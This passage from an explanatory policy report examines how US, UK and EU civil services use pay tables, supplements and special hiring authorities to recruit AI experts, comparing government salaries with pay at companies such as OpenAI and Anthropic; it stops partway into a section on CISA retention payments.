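# Civil service pay and special hiring authorities for recruiting AI experts

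## How governments set pay and hire staff

Most countries pay civil servants according to published pay tables and hire them through competitions open to any qualified person. Special pay and hiring authorities are legal exceptions that let an agency pay above the table, skip parts of the competition, or borrow someone from outside for a fixed period. Governments have long used these exceptions to recruit doctors, scientists and other specialists whom the ordinary rules failed to attract. They now also use them to recruit people who understand advanced AI, whom companies pay several times a government salary.

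Governments want AI experts for two kinds of work. Some experts test or regulate what companies build. Staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measure what new models can do and what risks they carry. Without such staff, a government has to rely on developers' own claims. Other experts build systems for agencies, such as software for benefit claims or tax records. A drive to recruit builders may do little to recruit testers. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced the Tech Force in December 2025, aiming to hire about 1,000 technologists a year, but the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* points out that the programme's published projects lean towards modernising old government systems and do not include evaluating frontier models. Newhouse (2026)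 reported in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* that in August 2026 OPM told agencies to build their staffing plans around technology recruiting and set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early-career workers.

### The General Schedule and its ceiling

The General Schedule (GS) is the main pay table for US federal white-collar staff. It has 15 grades of 10 steps each. The grade depends on the work, and the step depends mostly on time served. An employee with acceptable performance waits one year for each of the first three step increases, two years for each of the next three and three years for each of the last three, so moving from step 1 to step 10 takes 18 years. New recruits ordinarily start at step 1, and experienced specialists are usually in grades 13 to 15.

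Employees also receive locality pay, a percentage of the basic rate that varies with the place of work. For 2026, OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026) lists 33.94% for the Washington area, and its *Salary Table 2026-SF* (2026) lists 46.34% for the San Francisco area. A GS-13 employee at step 1 has a basic rate of about $90,900, which locality pay raises to $121,785 in Washington and $133,060 in San Francisco. Basic rates rose by 1% in January 2026 under an executive order dated 18 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2026).

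The law caps the highest General Schedule salaries, including locality pay, at level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate pay table for senior officials. Level IV is $197,200 in 2026.

| Grade | Washington, step 1 to step 10 | San Francisco, step 1 to step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GS-13 | $121,785 to $158,322 | $133,060 to $172,980 |
| GS-14 | $143,913 to $187,093 | $157,236 to $197,200 (ceiling from step 9) |
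| GS-15 | $169,279 to $197,200 (ceiling from step 6) | $184,950 to $197,200 (ceiling from step 3) |

The pay ceiling holds salaries down most where competition for AI staff is strongest. Without it, GS-15 step 10 would pay about $220,000 in Washington and $240,000 in San Francisco, based on the equal steps within each grade. With it, a San Francisco employee who reaches GS-15 step 3 gets no further step increases in pay and earns the same as a colleague at GS-14 step 9. Personnel officers call this pay compression.

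Personnel chiefs at large US federal agencies cite pay more often than any other barrier to hiring technical staff. The Chief Human Capital Officers (CHCO) Council, which brings these officials together, surveyed its members in January 2026. Its *2025 Report to Congress* (2026) found that 76% of respondents put uncompetitive compensation among their top three barriers to hiring "digital talent", a category that includes AI. The next most common barrier, too little investment in recruitment, drew 36%. The sample is small, since the council covers about two dozen agencies and about a third of its members did not answer. Respondents were also judging their own agencies' obstacles without data on candidates who turned them down. Still, the gap between the two figures is wide, and nearly three quarters of respondents gave the same answer the year before.

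### How a job gets its grade

An agency cannot simply put a sought-after recruit in a higher grade, because grades are assigned to posts rather than people. Congress laid down this principle in the Classification Act of 1949, and the grades are still defined in statute. OPM's *Introduction to the Position Classification Standards* (1991) traces the present system to that act. The U.S. Code defines GS-1, for instance, as covering work under immediate supervision "with little or no latitude for the exercise of independent judgment", and the higher grades cover work of greater difficulty and responsibility.

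A manager writes a position description, which lists the job's duties, how much supervision it involves and what knowledge it requires. A classifier in the personnel office compares the description with OPM's published standards and assigns an occupational series (the line of work) and a grade. OPM's *What responsibilities do federal agencies have for position classification and job grading* explains that agencies must measure each job against those standards, not against other jobs, so that similar jobs in different agencies get the same grade.

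Suppose two people apply for a GS-14 job testing AI models, one from a university laboratory and one with a company offer worth many times the salary. The job has the same grade whoever gets it. To offer more, a manager has to either show that the duties are harder, by rewriting the job description and having the job reclassified, or use one of the special authorities.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024), updating an outdated position description can delay hiring by weeks or months if it needs a full job analysis, and nobody publishes figures on how often this happens. AI posts are more prone to this delay than most because their duties change quickly and an agency creating its first model-testing job has no earlier description to copy.

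OPM is revising the standards. Its *FY 2026-2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) sets a target of moving half of them to a "skills-based" framework in fiscal 2026 and all of them in fiscal 2027. The revision could make it easier to describe AI work accurately and to recruit people without the expected degree. It would not change the link between post and grade, because that is in the statute.

### An ordinary competitive hire

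Most permanent federal jobs are in the competitive service, where agencies fill posts through open competition. About 1.2 million people held such jobs in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). OPM's *Hiring Elements End-to-End Hiring Roadmap* divides the hiring process into steps and sets a maximum number of calendar days for each, for a total of 80.

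Before announcing a vacancy, a manager confirms that the staffing plan has room for the post, requests the hire and reviews the position description, with one day for each step. Since October 2025, a strategic hiring committee at every agency has also had to approve each vacancy. The manager and the personnel office then have five days to confirm the job analysis, which identifies the tasks and the skills they require, and to choose an assessment method. The personnel office takes two more days to write the announcement and post it on USAJOBS, the government's job site. Under the Merit Hiring Plan, a set of changes that the White House and OPM issued in May 2025, announcements for jobs at GS-5 and above include four essay questions, one of them about how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities.

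Applications come in over 10 days. The personnel office then has 15 days to evaluate them, one of the two longest allowances in the model. Staff check applicants' eligibility (in most cases US citizenship and a minimum age) and then their minimum qualifications, before scoring and ranking those who remain. Veterans' preference moves eligible former service members up the ranking. Direct-hire authority removes this rating and ranking.

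Assessing applicants has been the weakest part of hiring for technical jobs. The Federation of American Scientists reported that 90% of openly advertised competitive vacancies relied only on a résumé check by personnel staff and a questionnaire in which applicants rated themselves. This method favors applicants who describe themselves confidently, and a personnel officer with no background in machine learning can hardly correct for that. Congress addressed the problem in the Chance to Compete Act of 2024, and the Merit Hiring Plan now requires at least one technical or alternative assessment in each competitive hire and bars agencies from ranking people by self-assessment unless OPM gives permission. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) put the share of positions with competency-based assessments at roughly 20% in fiscal 2024, against a target of 100% in fiscal 2027.

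The ranking produces a certificate, the list of candidates the manager may consider. Under the "rule of many", which OPM finalized in September 2025, the agency limits the list by setting a cut-off score or a number of candidates. The manager then has 15 days to read the applications, hold interviews, check references and choose. In fiscal 2024, 88% of hiring managers reported making a selection. Of those who did not, 39% were dissatisfied with every candidate on the list. Averages based on completed hires exclude searches that end without a selection.

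In OPM's model, a tentative offer follows, with three days for checks and acceptance, then ten days to start the background investigation, two for the official offer and 14 for the recruit to leave the old job and report for work. In total, the model allows 54 days up to acceptance of the tentative offer and 26 afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists reported actual averages of 55 days from the request to an accepted offer and another 46 to the start date. If both sources are referring to the tentative offer, almost all of the extra time comes after the candidate accepts it.

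Background checks and security clearances account for much of that wait in sensitive posts. Even among the fastest 90% of cases in early 2024, an initial secret clearance took 87 days on average and an initial top secret clearance took 174, and a candidate with a job offer from a company may not wait that long. Agencies can grant an interim clearance so that a recruit can start sooner, but the Institute for Law & AI found that they do so unevenly.

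The latest overall average time to hire in the US federal government is 87 days, and the target remains 80. Adam Starr, chief information officer of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), gave the 87-day figure in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* when OPM issued a memorandum on using AI in federal hiring. Robles (2026) reported on the memorandum in *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* on 28 August 2026. Many accounts still repeat an older figure of about 100 days. FedManager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines* reported 101.2 days for fiscal 2023, a day more than the year before, and OPM's baseline for fiscal 2024 is 101 days.

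Hiring has probably become faster, but it is hard to tell by how much. USA Staffing, the hiring software that OPM provides to agencies, measures hiring time from when a manager validates the need for the post. *DHS Hiring* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that some parts of the Department of Homeland Security instead measured from the job announcement and others from the receipt of applications. The department has since moved all its components onto USA Staffing, but OPM acknowledges in its 2026 performance plan that complete and reliable government-wide hiring data still do not exist. The mix of jobs may also have shifted, since a hiring freeze ran through much of 2025 with exemptions for immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. All of these averages also cover the whole government, from clerks to engineers.

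### The British equivalents

The British civil service has fewer grades. From lowest to highest, those below the Senior Civil Service are Administrative Assistant, Administrative Officer, Executive Officer, Higher Executive Officer, Senior Executive Officer, Grade 7 and Grade 6. Experienced specialists and team leaders are usually in Grades 7 and 6. The Senior Civil Service consists of deputy directors, directors, directors general and permanent secretaries. As in the United States, the demands of the job determine the grade.

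Each British department sets its own pay ranges below the Senior Civil Service, rather than using a single pay table as in the United States, so a Grade 7 in one ministry may earn more than a Grade 7 in another. Yearly pay guidance from the Cabinet Office and the Treasury limits how much the average award may rise, and a department that wants to exceed that limit needs approval for a business case. Senior Civil Service pay follows a central framework, on which an independent review body advises. Britain has no equivalent of the American $197,200 limit, but the highest salaries need a Treasury minister's consent.

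The UK's Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the civil service to select people on merit, on the basis of fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, interprets this rule in its Recruitment Principles and audits departments' compliance. A competition is open if the department advertises the job publicly, and fair if it judges every applicant by the same criteria. Selection on merit means appointing the best available person who meets the required standard. A panel sifts the applications, interviews a shortlist and ranks the successful candidates, and the first offer goes to the highest-ranked. The Commission allows some exceptions, mostly for temporary appointments.

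### What the rules protect

Under the U.S. Code, the purpose of classification is "equal pay for substantially equal work", with pay varying according to the difficulty, responsibility and qualification requirements of the work and what employees contribute. What an outside employer would pay is not a factor. This protects people with less bargaining power, since two analysts who do the same job get the same grade even if only one negotiates well. It also means that a shortage of AI researchers, however severe, does not justify grading their jobs higher.

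Open competition guards against patronage. Until the Pendleton Act of 1883, political affiliation and personal connections largely decided who got US federal jobs, a practice known as the spoils system. In Britain, the Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854 criticised similar appointments by favour and recommended competitive examinations. Public notice, common criteria and a written ranking leave a record that a rejected applicant or an auditor can examine. Any authority that lets a manager pick a candidate directly removes some of that record. This matters more in an office that regulates companies, because the obvious recruits are those companies' employees and the manager's former colleagues.

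Fixed pay tables also control cost. American agencies may employ only as many people as Congress funds, and a published table lets a budget office predict what a given number of posts will cost. British pay guidance controls cost by limiting yearly increases. A supplement for fifty AI researchers would add very little to either government's spending, but the statisticians, engineers and cybersecurity staff on the same grades could then ask for one too.

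## How large the pay gap is and how it is measured

To set a supplement for AI staff, an agency needs an estimate of the gap it wants to close, and the available estimates differ enormously. A simple definition helps to compare them:

pay gap = 1 − (government total compensation ÷ industry total compensation)

Total compensation is base salary plus bonus, company shares and the employer's pension contribution. If an agency offers $150,000 and a company offers $600,000, the gap is 75% of the company's offer. Small differences between large gaps matter because the company pays five times as much as the government at a gap of 80%, ten times as much at 90% and twenty times as much at 95%.

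Much of the disagreement about the size of the pay gap comes from which employers the civil service is compared with. An agency that tests AI models could lose a candidate to a bank's software team or to a company such as OpenAI, and those employers pay on very different scales. Official statistics cover the whole market for software and science jobs, where researchers at leading AI companies are too few to noticeably change the average. An AI company's accounts cover only one unusual employer, and they include everyone on its payroll, such as sales staff.

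Shares make the pay gap harder still to measure. Suppose a company grants an engineer shares worth $400,000, which vest (become the engineer's property) in equal parts over four years. At their grant value, they add $100,000 a year to the engineer's pay. If the share price triples soon afterwards, they add $300,000 a year, and an agency has to compete with that figure. Staff at a company that has not gone public usually have to wait for a listing or a company-approved sale before they can sell their shares. 宁 (2026) points out in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, that salary arrives every month, while the value of options is set by the next round of investors and only an outside buyer turns them into money.

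### The official gap: comparing similar jobs

The US government calculates an official pay gap each year because a 1990 law, the Federal Employees Pay Comparability Act, ties locality pay to it. The calculation uses two surveys by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. One gives average salaries by occupation and area, and the other shows how pay within an occupation rises with the level of the work. The Bureau combines them to estimate what non-federal employers around Washington pay for, say, accounting work at the GS-13 level. The Federal Salary Council, an advisory body, then compares these estimates with General Schedule rates.

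The Federal Salary Council's *Level of Comparability Payments for January 2026* (2025) put non-federal salaries in March 2024 at 56.57% above basic General Schedule rates, averaged across localities. Locality pay, which averaged 25.54% that year, closed part of the difference. The official gap is what remains, 1.5657 ÷ 1.2554 − 1, or 24.72% of federal pay. The definition above measures the gap as a share of non-federal pay, which gives 1 − 1 ÷ 1.2472, or about 20%.

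The law aims to cut the official gap to 5%. In January 2026 its formula would have raised locality pay by 18.88% on average, costing $24 billion in the first year, but President Trump kept locality rates where they were. Presidents or Congress have overridden the formula every year since 1994. For January 2027 it would add 20.6%, according to the president's August 2026 letter to Congress, which the news site MeriTalk quoted. In the letter, Trump instead proposed freezing most federal pay, as GovExec's *Trump formally proposes pay freeze for most federal workers* (2026) reported. He argued that a freeze would not harm recruitment, but granted law enforcement officers a 3.8% raise to improve recruitment for their jobs. Congress can override such a plan, as it did in 2019.

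The President's Pay Agent, which receives the council's figures, consists of the secretary of labor and the directors of OPM and the Office of Management and Budget. Its *Report on Locality-Based Comparability Payments for the General Schedule* (2025) called the council's method flawed and the results implausible. It objected that a single percentage covers every white-collar occupation in an area, so cybersecurity specialists and accountants in Washington get the same locality rate. It recommended separate pay ranges for different occupations and a comparison that includes pensions and health insurance.

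The council's own memorandum shows how fragile the data can be. In Dothan, Alabama, one anomalous salary estimate for GS-13 work moved the area's measured disparity by almost 48 percentage points in a year. Still, both sides have an interest in the size of the measured gap, because the Pay Agent was defending a president's refusal to fund the increase and employee organisations hold six of the council's nine seats. *Federal Workforce*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that since 2019 the two bodies have considered ways to make the estimates more credible without agreeing on any.

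### The Congressional Budget Office: comparing similar workers

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses the budget and the economy for Congress, compares people instead of jobs. CBO's *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024) matched federal employees with private-sector employees at large firms who had similar education, occupation, experience, location and demographic traits, and it counted benefits as well as pay. The table gives federal pay relative to private pay, so a minus sign means the government pays less.

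| Highest education | Wages | Benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +17% | +88% | +40% |
| Bachelor's degree | −10% | +44% | +5% |
| Master's degree | −17% | +28% | −4% |
| Doctorate or professional degree | −29% | +1% | −22% |
| All levels | −10% | +43% | +5% |

On this measure, the government pays its workforce as a whole slightly more than large private employers would. For people with a bachelor's degree, better benefits more than make up for lower wages. But people with doctorates or professional degrees, about a tenth of the federal workforce, are paid less in government, because their benefits cost about $35 an hour in both sectors while their wages average $62 an hour in government and $87 in the private sector.

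Federal wages have also been falling relative to private-sector wages. Between 2011 and 2015, federal employees with a bachelor's degree earned 5% more than their private-sector counterparts, but by 2022 they earned 10% less. CBO attributed most of the overall decline to across-the-board raises that were smaller than private wage growth, so a pay freeze in 2027 would probably widen the gap again.

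### Why the two methods disagree

The council's data imply a salary gap of about 20%, while CBO's imply a wage gap of about 10%. Promotion may account for part of the difference between the two estimates. Some evidence suggests that federal employees reach senior posts sooner than company employees. If so, comparing similar jobs can mean comparing a federal employee with eight years' experience to a company employee with fifteen. CBO largely avoids this problem by adjusting for years of experience, but it sorts occupations into only 22 broad groups, so it cannot tell whether two people in "computer and mathematical" work do similar jobs.

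CBO's choice of private employers, by contrast, increases its estimate of the gap. It used large firms, which pay better than small ones, while the council's surveys include employers of every size. Without the adjustment for employer size, CBO's 10% gap would shrink to 4%. CBO also looked at nearly all federal civilian employees in 2022, while the council looked at General Schedule salaries in March 2024.

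For highly educated staff, both methods show that federal salaries fall short. CBO's 22% is the better starting point for AI researchers, many of whom have doctorates, because the council does not break its figure down by education. But 22% is almost certainly too low for them. It is an average, and CBO found that for people with doctorates and professional degrees, the 90th percentile of wages was much lower in government than in the private sector. CBO also left out stock options, on the grounds that the benefits it omitted cost employers less, on average, than those it included. That is reasonable for the economy as a whole, but at the leading AI companies, shares can be worth more than salary.

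CBO may also overstate the value of the government's offer to recruits, because it values a pension at what it costs the government, which can be more than a recruit thinks it is worth. Someone who joins at 26 has to stay for 31 years, paying in 4.4% of salary, to qualify for an immediate pension, and most people leave before then. A researcher who plans to spend two years testing models could reasonably value the pension at close to nothing.

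Job security is harder to value in dollars, and CBO discussed it without giving an estimate. Federal jobs offer more security than many private ones, but term appointments offer little. The comparison also leaves out the value of working from home. In 2022, 37% of federal employees in computing and mathematical jobs usually worked from home, compared with 56% of their private-sector counterparts. CBO cited research finding that US workers would give up about 8% of their salary, on average, to work from home half the time.

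### What AI companies pay

US employers have to state a wage when they sponsor a foreign worker, so visa filings show some of the base salaries AI companies pay. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, reported Business Insider's findings from OpenAI's filings for October to December 2025, when the company hired more than 60 foreign employees. Base salaries for AI researchers ran from $245,000 to $685,000. Engineers could earn up to about $500,000, and sales staff between $165,000 and $290,000. The lowest researcher salary was $47,800 above the General Schedule ceiling for 2026.

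The filings leave out shares and bonuses. Fore (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI's share awards averaged $1.5 million per employee across a staff of about 4,000. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of figures shown to investors, put that average at about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before they went public. The awards equalled 46% of OpenAI's projected revenue for 2025, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies in the year before they went public. OpenAI is therefore an outlier even within its own industry, and its pay is a poor guide to what an AI engineer earns at a bank or a small start-up.

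OpenAI's British subsidiary had total staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 employees in 2025, according to its accounts (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a summary of a Guardian report, put salaries at £87 million and shares at £168 million, or about £790,000 and £1.5 million per person. The average package was about £2.3 million, up from £1.1 million the year before.

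Most of those 110 people probably received less than the average. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), another account of the Guardian's report, pay within the office varies widely, and researchers get the largest packages. The office also has sales, marketing and government affairs teams.

Anthropic's costs per employee look similar. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put them at more than $100,000 a month, or over $1.2 million a year. This figure very probably includes shares, since it is well above the top of OpenAI's posted salary range for researchers.

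### The gap for an engineer and for a senior researcher

An early-career engineer hired in San Francisco at GS-13 step 1 would earn $133,060, and a senior AI researcher at the General Schedule ceiling would earn $197,200. The two ends of OpenAI's salary range for researchers, $245,000 and $685,000, can stand in for what each would earn in industry. The lower figure is high for someone just out of university, but GS-13 is also a high grade for that person.

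On base salary alone, the engineer's gap is 46% (1 − 133,060 ÷ 245,000). It would be 50% for the same job in Washington, where locality pay is lower. The researcher's gap is 71% (1 − 197,200 ÷ 685,000).

Pensions narrow both gaps slightly. CBO's data for people with doctorates and professional degrees imply that deferred benefits, mostly pensions and the employer's payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare, are worth about 29% of wages in government and 17% in large companies. Adding these benefits brings the government packages to about $172,000 and $254,000, and the company packages to $286,000 and $799,000.

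Shares have a much larger effect. In OpenAI's London accounts, they came to 1.93 times salaries. At that ratio, the engineer would receive another $473,000 a year in shares, and the researcher another $1.32 million.

| What the comparison includes | Early-career engineer | Senior AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Base salary only | 46% | 71% |
| Salary and deferred benefits | 40% | 68% |
| Salary, deferred benefits and shares | 77% | 88% |
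| The same, if the shares lose half their value | 67% | 83% |
| The same, if the shares double in value | 86% | 93% |

Excluding shares, the company offers the engineer 1.7 times the government package and the researcher about three times. Including shares raises those multiples to more than four and more than eight. The ratio of shares to salary is an average from a single company in an exceptionally good year. Junior staff usually receive a smaller proportion of their pay in shares than senior staff do, so the 77% gap is probably too high for most early-career engineers and the 88% gap may be too low for a leading researcher.

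A supplement that doubled the researcher's salary to $394,400 would narrow the gap only from 88% to 76%, even if deferred benefits rose in proportion. A similar increase would bring the engineer's salary to $266,120, which is more than the company's base salary. These figures suggest that an agency competing on pay has a much better chance with junior staff, or with people whose alternative is an employer that grants few shares. Agencies with their own pay scales, such as CAISI and AISI, start from different salaries.

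### The largest offers

A few offers in 2025 were far larger than any of these averages. In July, reports circulated that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million to leading researchers for its new superintelligence laboratory. 宁 reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that Meta was making offers, and that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said they were real and cheap compared with the value such people create. In the same account, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure lumped together several kinds of pay. 凤凰网 mentions reports of multi-year Meta packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

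A $100 million signing bonus is worth $100 million in the first year, whereas a $100 million package spread over four years is worth $25 million a year and may depend on the share price and on the employee staying. A salary at the General Schedule ceiling is more than 99% below either annual figure. Such offers went to very few people and can't be used to estimate what an agency would have to pay for a competent model tester.

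In 宁's view, companies bid for these researchers based on what they would lose if a rival hired them. Training a leading model can cost more than $100 million, and one person who improves the training method may save tens of millions in computing. The premium therefore depends on how much cash the companies have and how much they are spending on data centres, and it could shrink if that spending slowed. Even with high pay, Meta lost 785 research scientists over one year while hiring 778, according to People in AI data that 宁 cites.

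### Pay and tax at the EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, hires under EU staff rules. It has recruited technology specialists as contract agents, who start on fixed-term contracts and are paid according to a published salary grid. Like the General Schedule, the grid leaves little room to match an outside offer.

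These salaries are worth more than they appear because EU staff pay no national income tax on them. The EU instead deducts its own tax, at rates that rise from 8% to 45%, along with pension and other contributions. Staff who move from another country to take the job can also qualify for an expatriation allowance, generally 16% of basic salary and family allowances combined.

Comparing gross salaries can therefore exaggerate the gap with private employers in Brussels. If, for illustration, deductions took 25% of an EU salary and 45% of a company salary, an EU employee on €80,000 would keep €60,000, and a company would have to pay about €109,000 to match that. The EU salary would be 27% lower before deductions but equal after them. An advantage of that size would offset much of the pay gap with an ordinary technology employer, but very little of the gap with OpenAI's London average of £2.3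 million.

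## Supplements to the ordinary federal pay table

US agencies can raise a salary offer in several ways while keeping the job on the General Schedule. They can start a recruit on a higher step, pay bonuses for joining or staying, and repay student loans. OPM can also approve higher rates for a whole occupation or a much higher salary for a single post, and agencies can place a few senior technical jobs above GS-15. Writing for OPM in *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton (2025) reminded agencies that most of these supplements need no OPM approval.

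General Schedule salaries are capped at $197,200. A separate aggregate pay limit covers almost everything an employee receives in a calendar year, including bonuses. *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (Kupor, 2025) lists this limit as $253,100 for 2026. The limit is $292,300 for senior technical staff if OPM has certified their agency's performance appraisal system.

| Supplement | Section of title 5, U.S. Code | Largest amount | Who approves it | Ceiling |
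|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher starting step | 5333 | Step 10, which pays 30% more than step 1 | Agency | Salary of $197,200 |
| Recruitment or relocation incentive | 5753 | 25% of salary for each year of promised service, for up to four years | Agency, or OPM for up to 50% a year | Aggregate limit |
| Retention incentive | 5754 | 25% of salary for an individual, 10% for members of a group | Agency, or OPM for up to 50% | Aggregate limit |
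| Student loan repayment | 5379 | $10,000 a year and $60,000 in all | Agency | Outside the aggregate limit |
| Special rate | 5305 | Varies by occupation, grade and place | OPM | Salary of $197,200 |
| Critical position pay | 5377 | Salary of $253,100 | OPM, after consulting the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | $253,100, unless the president approves more |
| Senior-level (SL) or scientific and professional (ST) post | 5376 | Salary of $228,000 | OPM allots the posts and the agency sets the salary | $209,600, or $228,000 with a certified appraisal system |

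### Extra pay for one employee

An agency can start a recruit above step 1 if the person has superior qualifications or the agency has a special need for their skills. It must approve the higher step before the recruit starts work and cannot correct the salary afterwards. The higher step lasts as long as the employee stays in the grade and counts towards the pension. The pay ceiling can limit the gain. In San Francisco, a GS-15 recruit can gain at most $12,250 because the ceiling applies from step 3.

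Recruitment incentives are for jobs that an agency expects to have trouble filling. The recruit signs an agreement to serve six months to four years, and the agency can pay at the start, in instalments or at the end. Someone who leaves early normally has to repay the part they have not earned. Relocation incentives follow similar rules but go to current federal employees who move to a job in another area, so a recruit from a company does not qualify.

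An agency can pay a retention incentive only if it concludes that it needs to keep the employee, because of unusual qualifications or a special need, and that the employee would probably leave without the money. It cannot start the incentive while the employee is serving under a recruitment agreement. Student loan repayments require at least three years of service, and the agency pays the lender directly.

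### Higher salaries for a job

A special rate raises pay for everyone in a given occupation, grade and area where agencies struggle to hire or keep staff. Employees receive the special rate or their locality rate, whichever is higher. The pay ceiling makes special rates least useful for senior staff. *2025 Annual Review of Special Rates (Results)* (Kupor, 2025) lists 533 special rates that the ceiling limits in 2026, all but one of them in grades 14 and 15.

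Critical position pay avoids that ceiling by replacing the normal salary for one post. The post must require an extremely high level of expertise and be critical to the agency's mission, and the higher salary must be necessary to recruit or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person. The law allows no more than 800 such posts across the government at any time.

SL posts are for senior specialists whose work ranks above GS-15 but who do not mainly manage people. ST posts are for high-level research and development, which could include designing new methods for testing AI models. Neither receives locality pay, and the range starts at $151,661, which is less than a GS-15 at step 1 earns in Washington. The maximum at a certified agency is $30,800 above the General Schedule ceiling. An agency cannot give a mid-career engineer one of these posts just to raise the salary, because the work has to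 rank above GS-15.

### A GS-14 engineer with every supplement

Suppose an agency hires a machine-learning engineer from a company at GS-14, step 10, and the engineer works for all of 2026. The agency pays a recruitment incentive for one year of service, repays $10,000 of student loans and awards a $25,000 performance bonus. Newhouse (2026) reported in *$25,000 bonuses for top-performing feds?* that OPM made bonuses of that size easier to award in September 2026, although it had recently capped the share of employees who can receive the top two performance ratings.

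| | Washington | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Salary at step 1 | $143,913 | $157,236 |
| Salary at step 10 | $187,093 | $197,200 |
| Recruitment incentive (25%) | $46,773 | $49,300 |
| Performance bonus | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Total that counts towards the limit | $258,866 | $271,500 |
| Excess over $253,100, which the agency pays in January 2027 | $5,766 | $18,400 |
| Student loan repayment | $10,000 | $10,000 |
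| Received in 2026 | $263,100 | $263,100 |

The bonus takes the engineer's pay over the limit. The agency can pay the excess later, but it then counts towards the 2027 limit. The engineer cannot also receive a relocation incentive, because they are new to government, or a retention incentive, because they have a recruitment agreement. An IT special rate is also unlikely to help, because the government-wide rates described in *Special Salary Rates for IT Workers* (Romero, 2000) went no higher than GS-12.

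The full package is $18,100 more than the lowest base salary in OpenAI's 2025 visa filings for researchers, not counting company shares. But the recruitment incentive ends with the service agreement, and the employee must earn another top rating to receive the bonus again.

A longer service agreement would not avoid the limit. For four years of service, the Washington engineer's recruitment incentive could be worth a full year's salary, $187,093. Even without a performance bonus, only $66,007 of that would fit under the limit in the first year. If pay and the limit stayed the same, the engineer would receive the whole sum over three calendar years. Critical position pay at its usual maximum would raise salary alone to the $253,100 limit, so with the loan repayment the engineer would receive the same $263,100. Its advantage is that the extra salary would continue in later years and count towards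 a pension.

### The special rate for information technology staff

In 2022 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and several other agencies asked OPM for higher pay for information technology (IT) specialists, computer engineers and computer scientists across the government. OPM approved the special rate in January 2023 and let each agency decide whether to adopt it. Federal News Network's *OPM's Special Salary Rate for federal IT employees narrows gap* put the number of eligible employees at about 100,000.

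The proposed tables favoured junior staff. In Washington, pay would have risen by 27% at GS-5 step 1, from $42,870 to $54,360, but by only 3.4% at GS-15 step 1, from $155,700 to $161,000. Some senior staff would have gained nothing because they were already at that year's ceiling of $183,500.

Agencies had to fund the raises themselves. Federal News Network's *VA opts into Special Salary Rate for IT workforce* reported that the Department of Agriculture expected to spend nearly $51 million in 2023 on raises for more than 3,700 employees, or about $13,800 each. VA's raises averaged $18,000. At those averages, raises for all 100,000 eligible employees would cost between $1.4 billion and $1.8 billion a year. Agriculture's chief information officer told staff that funding was not available. One alternative was to give raises only to outstanding performers, but employees objected that the department's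 appraisal system had only two ratings, "fully successful" and "not fully successful".

OPM put the plan for a special salary rate on hold. According to Federal News Network's *OMB tells agencies to target the use of special salary rate* (2023), OMB then told agencies that they would get no new money for the rate and should restrict it to the jobs, grades or places where they had the most trouble. Ann Dunkin, then chief information officer at the Department of Energy, said that OMB had doubted the need for the rate and told agencies they could not afford it. MeriTalk's report on her remarks described this as a veto.

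The Department of Defense had a different objection. Venice Goodwine, the Air Force's chief information officer, said her workforce had 31 specialties in IT and cyberspace, and that a rate for one occupational series would disadvantage the other 30. She added that by GS-14 or GS-15, many technical staff have moved into management series that the rate did not cover. AI teams would have the same problem, since an agency may classify one model tester as a computer scientist and another as a statistician.

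Only VA went ahead, in July 2023, using its own powers under the PACT Act, a 2022 law on veterans' health care. Federal News Network reported an average raise of 17% for more than 7,000 staff. The act also provided money for the raises, according to HR Dive. A VA official put the pay gap with industry at about 60% in Federal Times' *IT workers at VA get 17% pay boost to narrow gap* (2023). If that means companies paid 60% more than VA, they still paid about 37% more after the raise.

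VA has probably dropped the special rate since then. iQuasar's *VA to end special salary rate for IT workers*, a post on a company forum, said that VA would move its IT staff back to ordinary General Schedule pay from 2025 without cutting anyone's salary. The post is a weak source, but VA's own recruitment supports the claim. VA's August 2026 vacancy notice, *IT Specialist (APPSW)*, offered $125,776 to $163,514 for a GS-14 job, the same as the ordinary pay range for places without their own locality rate. The notice also ruled out recruitment and relocation incentives.

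OPM still uses special rates for other occupations. In January 2026 it gave certain law enforcement staff an extra 2.8%, which OPM's *2026 special rates for certain law enforcement personnel* justified by citing the administration's priorities on border security and public safety. Agencies can request a special rate for AI staff at any time of year, but would again need money to pay for it.

### Retention payments at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency

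The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, funded supplements but paid them too widely. In 2015, its predecessor created a programme to retain specialists who might leave for private companies. Some employees received a 10% group incentive based on their duties, and others an individual incentive of 20% to 25% based on professional certifications.

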